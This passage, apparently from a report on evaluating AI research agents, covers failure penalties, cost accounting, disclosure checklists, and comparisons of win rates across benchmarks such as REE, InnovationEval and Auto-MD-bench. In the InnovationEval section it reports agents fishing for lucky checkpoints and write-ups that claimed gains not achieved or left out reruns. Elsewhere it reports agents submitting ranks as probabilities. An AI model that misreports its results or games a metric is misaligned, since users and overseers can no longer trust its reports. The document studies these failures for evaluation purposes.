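| Worst valid score | −0.30 | −0.90 | 0 |

C has no intervals because it submits the same file every time. The intervals for A's and B's rates assume a correlation of 0.5 between runs of the same task, so 60 runs count as 30 independent runs. The intervals for the means use the standard deviation of the 20 task averages, which is 0.11 for A and 0.30 for B.

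The worst valid score shows how bad a valid result can be, which neither mean shows. In one run, B delivered a valid result almost as far below the baseline as the reference is above it. A user who deployed that result without checking it would be worse off than if B had delivered nothing and the old model had stayed in place.

Below the table, evaluators should give the paired difference between the agents, since overlapping intervals for A and B don't settle which is better. Suppose the task-by-task differences have a standard deviation of 0.29 when failures are worth 0. B then leads by 0.15, with an interval from 0.01 to 0.29. If failures are worth −1, B's averages vary much more between tasks, and the standard deviation of the differences might be 0.55. A then leads by 0.10, but the interval runs from a lead of 0.36 for A to a lead of 0.16 for B. The evidence that B is better when failures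 are worth 0 is therefore stronger than the evidence that A is better when they are worth −1. The break-even penalty of 0.6 is also an estimate, and evaluators can find its range by resampling the tasks and recalculating it each time.

### Cost and time

Failed runs can cost more than successful ones. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026) compared seven harnesses on one software task and found that the median failed run used 181,806 input tokens, against 81,510 for the median completed run. The paper calculates the cost of a job from completed runs only and reports the cost of failures separately, because a combined average would describe neither kind of run.

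Other work counts the resources spent on failures when calculating the resources used per success. *DelegateEval* (2026), on agents that perform services for outside clients, divides all resources used, including those spent on failed and unfinished tasks, by the number of accepted deliveries. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends reporting the cost per attempt and the cost per verified success, together with the prices used.

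The choice matters for A and B. Suppose each of A's runs costs $20, whether or not it succeeds, while B's valid runs cost $24 each and its failed runs $44 each.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Total for 60 runs | $1,200 | $1,800 |
| Average cost of a valid run | $20 | $24 |
| Total cost per valid result | $21 | $43 |
| Total cost per win | $67 | $67 |
| Total running time | 600 hours | 660 hours |
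| Running time per valid result | 10.5 hours | 15.7 hours |

B costs 20% more than A by the first average, about twice as much per valid result, and no more per win. Evaluators can print the total cost and the counts so that readers can divide by whichever outcome they are paying for. Void runs should have their own cost line because the evaluators caused them.

Costs can also change how a reader judges a quality score. Li and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 0.739 over three runs and GPT-5.5 averaged 0.663. Their best scores from three runs were much closer, at 0.790 and 0.772. Opus cost $89.90 per task and GPT-5.5 cost $16.50, so someone who can run an agent three times and recognise the best result would get nearly the same quality from GPT-5.5 for less than a fifth of the price. These cost estimates use public prices without discounts for repeated input, so an actual bill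 could be lower.

### Results for each task

The last part of the report lists every task, with the raw score of each run next to the baseline and the reference. For 20 tasks and three agents, this is a table of 20 rows. A summary by kind of task can go above it:

| Kind of task | Tasks | A: valid runs | A: wins | A: valid-runs mean | B: valid runs | B: wins | B: valid-runs mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
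| Tabular data | 8 | 24 of 24 | 9 | 0.12 | 22 of 24 | 14 | 0.30 |
| Images | 6 | 17 of 18 | 6 | 0.10 | 17 of 18 | 11 | 0.45 |
| Long simulations | 6 | 16 of 18 | 3 | 0.07 | 3 of 18 | 2 | 0.15 |

Fifteen of B's 18 failures were on the six simulation tasks. On the other 14 tasks, B failed in three of 42 runs, and its mean over valid runs was 2.5 times A's on the tabular tasks and 4.5 times A's on the image tasks.

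A user could therefore give the simulations to A and everything else to B. With failures worth 0, this combination would have averaged

$$\frac{22 \times 0.30 + 17 \times 0.45 + 16 \times 0.07}{60} \approx 0.256$$

It would have failed five times, so its mean with failures worth −1 would be 0.173. Both figures are better than either agent's own, so a user with these tasks might not need to choose between A and B. But the evaluators found this split after seeing the results, so it needs a test on new tasks. The split would be more convincing if the logs showed a clear cause, such as B starting simulations that could not finish within the time limit.

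If B's failures had been spread evenly over all 20 tasks, the totals would be the same but no such split would help. The Princeton researchers also distinguish an agent that always fails on the same tasks, which allows a targeted remedy, from one that fails on different tasks each time, which does not. *GUI-HARVEST* sorts tasks into those where every run scored above zero, those where none did, and those with mixed outcomes. The same sorting works for valid runs. B might have three valid runs on 11 tasks, one or two on six tasks, and none on the other three.

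Reporting results separately can also reveal different leaders. In the study by Li and colleagues, Opus 4.7 had the best average on three of the four kinds of task, but GLM-5.2 was narrowly ahead on puzzles. On GPU programming, Opus led when scored by the average of three runs, while GPT-5.5 led when scored by the best of the three.

### When one headline number is enough

A single number is defensible when one agent leads in every important row, because the choice of row then doesn't affect the ranking. It is also defensible when the test serves one known use and the users agree on how much to penalize a failure. If some users set the penalty at 0.2 and others at 1, no single average can rank A and B for all of them, and the break-even penalty, at which the two agents tie, is more useful.

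Chan and colleagues chose the share of attempts that win any medal as the headline metric for MLE-bench, and also published raw scores for each competition. Their figure for o1-preview is 16.9% with one attempt per competition, but 34.1% if any of eight attempts can win the medal, so the metric's name has to include the number of attempts.

The rule for selecting the result matters as much. *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam et al., 2026), a set of eight machine-learning research tasks, defines performance as an agent's best result on the held-out test set across all its iterations. This shows the best result the agent found, but selecting it by its test score inflates that score. If the headline number is meant to predict performance in use, the final submission should be chosen by the agent or by validation score.

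To fix a headline in advance, evaluators can write it out as a full sentence before the first run:

> The headline number is the mean score across all runs, with three runs on each of 20 equally weighted tasks and 12 hours per run. Each run's score is based on the agent's final submission. Failed runs score −0.3, and valid scores are limited to between −1 and 3.

They should publish the sentence with a date and the reason for choosing −0.3, and test the scoring code on pilot runs from other tasks. They should then report this number even if another is more flattering. They can report any average they think of later as an additional analysis.

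The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, supports this order of work. Its guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), advises evaluators to define the purpose and the quantity to be measured first, because those choices limit the claims they can make afterwards. The guide does not formally cover agents, but it notes that its practices also apply to many agent evaluations.

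### Conditions to disclose

Published results often lack the details that readers need to compare them. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined about 100,000 reported results on 635 benchmarks. At least one basic setting needed to reproduce the result was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. Where more than one organisation reported the same metric, the scores differed by more than a 5% threshold in about half the cases.

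Agents make the problem worse because a harness adds more settings. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, began their audit after finding that two scores for the same model on the same benchmark differed by about ten points when the harnesses were different. On a disclosure scale from 0 to 1, eight papers on agent benchmarks averaged 0.38 and four on older, static benchmarks averaged 0.66. None of the eight gave the cost of running the models. One person did all the scoring, and for MLE-bench used only the abstract and the code repository, so the figures are rough.

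In their survey, Zhang and colleagues recommend that every evaluation report the task and intended claim, the inputs and data version, the evaluator and scoring method, the sample and unit of averaging, and the conditions under which the result applies. For research agents, they also recommend reporting the starting resources, tools, time, computing power, retries and selection rules. An evaluation that combines several tasks should also report the weights, the denominators and the missing or failed runs.

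One of the survey's examples shows why the denominator belongs on the list. On the harder research tasks in AstaBench, a set of tests for scientific agents, an agent called Panda completed an average of 68.2% of the required steps per task, but it completed every step in only about 3% of tasks. The survey also reports that in 16% of AstaBench's checks, a step looked complete in the agent's paper but its code or files contradicted this.

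The checklist below combines the survey's items with several from other sources. Moghadasi and Ghaderi also ask for the harness version, run dates, costs and a count of failures by cause. Dates matter because a provider can replace the model behind a name without notice. The AAIMES Network's *What information should AI evaluators share?* adds reporting of uncertainty and conflicts of interest.

| Condition | What to state |
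|---|---|
| Claim | The intended use, and what the test is meant to show |
| Tasks | Versions of the data and grader, number of tasks, and any tasks left out |
| Starting resources | Data, baseline code, hints and pretrained models |
| Agent | Exact model, reasoning setting, harness version, tools and run dates |
| Limits | Time, hardware, spending and internet access |
| Attempts | Runs per task, retries, restarts, and who or what chose the final submission |
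| Scoring | Metric, baseline, reference, margin, and how people checked any automated judge |
| Averages | Weights, denominators and the value of a failed run |
| Failures | Counts by cause, with void and disqualified runs separate |
| Uncertainty | What each interval covers: repeated runs, new tasks or both |
| Cost | Total spending, running time and the prices used |
| Interests | Links between the evaluators and the agents' developers |
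| Withheld material | What the evaluators kept private, and why |

Evaluators can publish most of the evidence without giving away the test answers. A file with one row per run, listing the run's class, score, cost and time, is enough to recalculate every average in the table. Transcripts of the runs are also useful, once evaluators remove anything that reveals the answers. In *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines*, the records showed that agents had asked for a withheld file in eight attempts, which no score would have revealed. The AAIMES Network recommends describing how a private dataset was made and checked, and keeping a large part of it private.

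### What readers can conclude about A, B and C

The example supports these statements:

- B beat the baseline by the required margin in 27 of 60 runs, and A did so in 18.
- B left no valid result in 18 runs, and 15 of those were on long simulations.
- B had the higher average on these tasks for a user who loses less than 0.6 per failed run.
- With failures worth 0, B's lead over A probably extends to other tasks of this kind, though it could be very small.

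It does not support these:

- "C is the most reliable research agent." C delivered a file every time but did no research.
- "B gets 35% of the way from the baseline to the reference." This is true only of its valid runs, and the figure for all runs is 24.5% if failures are worth 0.
- "A is better when failures are expensive." A led on these tasks with failures worth −1, but the interval includes a lead for B, and above a cost of 1.9 the user should keep the baseline.
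- "B costs 20% more than A." This leaves out the $792 that B spent on failed runs.

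## What a high win rate does and does not show

*REE* (Xuan, 2026) reports one of the strongest results so far for AI research agents. On its benchmark of 100 problems, the Research Entrance Exam, Claude Opus 5.5 beat expert solutions on 86 problems and GPT-6.1 Sol did so on 81. Agents did far worse on several other tests from the same year that required a new method or a publishable paper.

### The wins in REE

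REE's problems come from active research in 23 domains, and experts in each domain reviewed them. An agent wins a problem if, within 12 hours, it improves the starting program enough to beat an established expert solution under comparable conditions. GLM-5.3 won 67 problems and Grok 4.7 won 61, according to EconoTimes.

Opus beat the expert solution by more than five points on 72 problems, which were most of its wins. It would still win most of the time if the evaluators required a margin that large.

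Each agent made only one run per problem. If the problems are independent, the Wilson interval for Opus's win rate is 78% to 91%. Opus won five more problems than Sol, which is too small a lead to rank them. Even if Opus won every problem that Sol won, the difference would fall just short of significance at the 5% level. Opus's lead of 19 problems over GLM-5.3 is significant at the 1% level regardless of how their wins overlap.

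On average, Opus and Sol surpassed the expert solutions within the first two hours. The agents may do in two hours what takes a specialist much longer, or nobody may have spent much time tuning the expert solutions for these problems. Evaluators could find out by giving specialists the same starting program and 12 hours.

### Where the gains come from

Xuan found that the agents' best solutions in REE mostly tailor or combine established methods. Zhong and colleagues found much the same in AGENT4SCI with older models. They sorted the changes three of their agents made to the published models into seven strategies. Opus 4.6 relied on tuning settings such as the learning rate in 56% of its runs and on changing the model's architecture in 44%. Codex tuned settings in 44% of its runs. It used each of three other strategies in 24%: feature engineering, extra training data made by altering existing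 examples, and new loss functions. These shares add up to more than 100%, so one run can fall into several categories. Changes designed for the particular scientific problem were rare for all three agents.

Opus achieved the largest gain in AGENT4SCI, 64.4% on the power-grid benchmark PFDelta, by adding a version of the evaluation metric to the training objective, increasing the weight of another term, and switching to a common learning-rate schedule. Zhong and colleagues describe such results as "auto-engineering, not auto-research". They also report that agents misjudged how new their ideas were and quickly settled into small variations on one approach. The added skills led to more varied changes that fitted the problem better, so some of this behavior may come from habit rather than a lack of ability.

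### Does it matter how an agent improved the score?

One view is that a measured improvement is research progress whatever its source. Someone who runs a power grid benefits from accurate predictions whether or not the method is original. Human researchers also tune and combine existing methods much of the time. To show that agents depend on routine engineering more than people do, someone would have to sort human papers on the same benchmarks into the same seven categories.

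*Singularity-Bench* (2026) supports this view in AI development. It gives agents six tasks in building AI systems and compares each agent's work with a human-built system on the same hardware. Opus 5.5 beat the human-built system in four of the five comparisons below and roughly matched it in the other.

| Task | Human-built system | Its result | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training (perplexity, lower is better) | OLMo 2 | 14.17 | 12.77 |
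| Mid-training | PRISM | 0.175 | 0.319 |
| Post-training | Miles | 0.539 | 0.533 |
| Serving a model (earnings per GPU-hour) | SGLang | $8.18 | $11.52 |
| Agent harness | Claude Code | 0.438 | 0.468 |

If agents can make training and serving AI models cheaper or better, they can speed up AI progress without inventing anything.

The opposing view is that a win rate does not measure the ability to find new methods or choose questions. A new training technique can help thousands of projects, while a well-tuned learning rate helps one model on one dataset. Gains from tuning also tend to run out, because adjusting a method can improve it only so far. On this view, an agent that wins 86% of the time on REE could still contribute little to a field once the easy improvements are gone.

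Both views can be right because they concern different uses of the win rate. A company that needs a better forecast quickly can rely on the win rate if its problem resembles the benchmark's. Predicting whether AI systems will take over whole research projects requires other evidence.

### When the agent has to find a new method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a more direct test of invention. In InnovationEval, an evaluation by the research group Epoch AI, agents must come up with a new technique as good as a published one that is withheld from them. The withheld technique was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a language model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had not seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours, a strong existing baseline to beat, and no internet access.

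A benchmark that counts any score above the baseline as a win would have counted Sol's method as one. On a generous assessment, the method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain over the baseline, but it made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared scores at similar training times and counted only the part of the method within the task's scope, the figure fell to 15%. Even that part seems to have come from earlier methods that Sol could access.

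Fable's method brought no improvement, though its write-up claimed one. Both agents repeated nearly identical training runs, which gives random variation more chances to produce a high score. Fable described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's write-up did not mention Sol's reruns.

This comparison covers one technique and two models, so it can't give a reliable success rate. It also puts the agents at a disadvantage, because people try many ideas and publish the ones that work. SDPO is one success from many human attempts, while each agent had one project. A fairer comparison would give several human teams the same baseline and 3,000 GPU-hour budget and record how many found anything as good.

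Newer models did not resolve the question, because their training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by building on a partial reimplementation of SDPO. Fable 5.1 tried to implement the technique but gave up after several bad experiments. Neither matched the original result, even though they no longer had to invent the technique. A lack of ideas therefore can't be the whole problem, and ResearchGym's runs with hints led to the same conclusion for an earlier model.

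Agents look better on *FrontierCS 2*, which also withholds a paper's contribution, because Opus 5.5 passed 58% of its runs. However, the agent could win by any method, including careful engineering, and it saw a development score as it worked. Opus 5.5 is also newer than the two models that had not seen SDPO. With so many differences, the two tests don't contradict each other.

### When no score tells the agent whether it is right

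Researchers often have to decide what evidence would answer a question, without a grader to report their progress. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on this kind of work in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, using "shadow evaluations". They gave an agent the central question of an unpublished paper, then asked the paper's authors to review the agent's version as they would a conference submission.

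The study used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. One was about personas and the other about TabPFN, a model for tabular data. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each, with $3,000 for model use, extra GPU credit, and full web access. It completed all the engineering without human help, but both sets of authors clearly rejected the resulting papers.

| Criterion | Personas | TabPFN |
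|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Significance | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Originality | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Overall | 2 of 6 | 1 of 6 |

Both papers were weaker in their testing and reporting than in their originality. The agents proposed directions close to those of the human authors, but tested them on small synthetic or hand-assembled datasets and presented weak negative results as real findings. They dropped their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and finished with more than half of the model budget unspent.

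Kirgis and colleagues told the agents to get AI reviews of their drafts, and in dozens of rounds the AI reviewer never recommended acceptance. These reviews raised many of the problems that human reviewers later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and did not redesign their experiments. An agent that can improve a metric for 12 hours may therefore still respond badly to written criticism.

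Two papers are very little evidence. The reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers, and having spent months on the same questions, they may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They released what material they could so that other experts can judge it, and they repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, which failed in nearly all the same ways. The original papers were a demanding standard, because the researchers picked high-quality work. To reduce the reviewers' bias, people outside the project could write papers on the same questions, to be mixed with the agents' papers before the review.

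Opus 4.8 was already an older model by the end of 2026, but newer models also have trouble with this kind of work. *FrontierPhysics* (2026) has 56 research tasks in nine areas of physics. Opus 5.5, the model with the most wins in REE, had the highest pass rate, passing 46 of 168 runs (27%). Human experts read all 168 runs and sorted the failures by cause. The most common cause was a lack of rigour, such as checking a result with an argument that already assumes it, followed by missing expert intuition. Gaps in physics knowledge and mistakes in execution were less important.

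None of the 135 follow-up papers in *Into the Unknown* met all of the scientists' conditions either, and most failed an integrity check.

| Test | What people supply | What counts as success | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REE | Problem, metric, working program | A better hidden score than the expert solution | Opus 5.5 | 86 of 100 problems |
| FrontierCS 2 | Problem, metric, code without the paper's contribution | A better hidden score than the original code | Opus 5.5 | 58% of runs |
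| InnovationEval | Goal, metric, strong baseline | The same gain as the withheld technique | GPT-5.6 Sol | 15% of the gain |
| FrontierPhysics | A physics research task | Passing the evaluation | Opus 5.5 | 27% of runs |
| Shadow evaluations | A research question | Acceptance by the original authors | Opus 4.8 | 0 of 2 papers |

The results in the last column use different units, and the tests cover different fields. The most useful comparison is between REE and FrontierPhysics, because the same model took both. Its success rate was 86% on REE and 27% on FrontierPhysics, so a high win rate on problems with a clear metric is weak evidence of how often the same model will succeed elsewhere. REE scores everything automatically, so it excludes research that requires physical experiments, new data or human judges.

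### Choosing the question

All of these tests give the agent a question to work on. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) defines research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results, but it measures only the last two. The model plans experiments on a fixed problem, and a separate coding agent carries them out. Across eight tasks, the best human expert needed 2.3 times as much computing as Opus 5.5 to reach the same score (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37).

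TasteVal also shows how much a trend can depend on the measure. The best models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while their final normalised performance in the same runs has doubled about every 14.6 months, with no recent acceleration. The rates can differ because a small gain in score can correspond to a large saving in computing if experts needed many more experiments to reach the same score.

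There is less evidence about how well AI models pick research problems. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) compared AI models' research with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions. Most human researchers would also struggle to choose better questions than a leading scholar in the field.

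The Fields medallist Shing-Tung Yau makes a similar distinction in Xinhua's *AI解题越来越快 科研人才怎样扬长避短* (2026), a report on training scientists now that AI solves problems so quickly. He argues that machines are much better at solving problems than at posing important ones. The report also covers the proof of the Riemann hypothesis by a mathematician working with an AI model. Mathematicians had tried to prove it for well over a century, so the proof is strong evidence against the idea that AI can only help with routine work. But people had posed the question long before, and a proof checker can tell whether an answer is correct.

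The claim that agents can find new methods should therefore be separate from the claim that they can choose good questions. AI has already contributed to new solutions to very hard problems, at least in mathematics, where proofs can be checked. It is much less clear whether agents can choose good questions, because judging a question may take years and few evaluators have tried to do it.

### What a single metric leaves out

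Even when a person chooses the question, the metric may cover only part of what they want. Codex and Autoresearch each beat the simple standard models on 14 of the 15 medical tasks in Auto-MD-bench. Most of those tasks measure how well a model ranks patients by risk. AUROC, for example, is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the outcome gets a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen patient without it.

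Doctors also need the predicted risks to be right. A model is well calibrated if about 20% of the patients to whom it assigns a 20% risk go on to have the outcome. Zhou and colleagues measure this with the expected calibration error. They put patients with similar predicted risks into groups and compare the average prediction with what happened:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert \bar{p}_b - \bar{y}_b \rvert$$

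Here $n_b$ is the number of patients in group $b$, $N$ is the total number of patients, $\bar{p}_b$ is the group's average predicted risk, and $\bar{y}_b$ is the share of the group that had the outcome. A perfect score is zero.

A model can have a high AUROC and very poor calibration. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients develop a disease, and an agent replaces each predicted risk with the patient's position in the ranking, from 0 for the lowest risk to 1 for the highest. The order of the patients stays the same, so the AUROC doesn't change. But the average predicted risk is now 50% while only 10% of patients develop the disease, so the calibration error is at least 0.40, and a doctor who used these predictions would treat many healthy people.

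Codex and Autoresearch beat the simple models but were less well calibrated, with average calibration errors of 0.086 and 0.075, compared with 0.027 for the simple models. In 14% of valid runs across all four agents, the agent submitted averaged ranks as if they were probabilities, and these runs account for 75% of the gap in calibration. A further 18% of the gap comes from another 9% of runs, in which the agent gave extra weight to rare outcomes during training and did not correct the probabilities afterwards.

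Poor calibration did not show up in the primary score. Two submissions for the UCI Diabetes task had AUROCs of 0.670 and 0.671, but their calibration errors were 0.006 and 0.154.

Zhou and colleagues then changed the objective in that task's description and ran each of the four agents three times with each version:

| Stated objective | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.676 | 0.172 |
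| Brier score | 0.640 | 0.061 |
| AUROC and calibration error | 0.683 | 0.016 |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, so it depends on both how the predictions are ordered and how well they are calibrated. Naming calibration error directly worked better, cutting that error by about 90% without lowering the AUROC. Neither of the two harmful practices appeared in those runs.

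The agents could therefore build well-calibrated models, but often didn't when the instructions mentioned only AUROC. The size of the effect is uncertain, because the test used only one task and one fairly cheap model, Qwen3.8 Flash. With AUROC alone as the objective, the calibration error had a standard deviation of 0.211 across runs, larger than its average, so a few very bad runs probably raised the average a lot. Stronger models may check calibration without being told to.

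For a model that doctors will use, the task description should name calibration and every other known requirement. But a good medical statistician would check calibration without being asked, and evaluators can't learn whether an agent would do the same if the description tells it to. They can test agents both ways by naming calibration in half of the runs, measuring it in all of them, and reporting the two halves separately.
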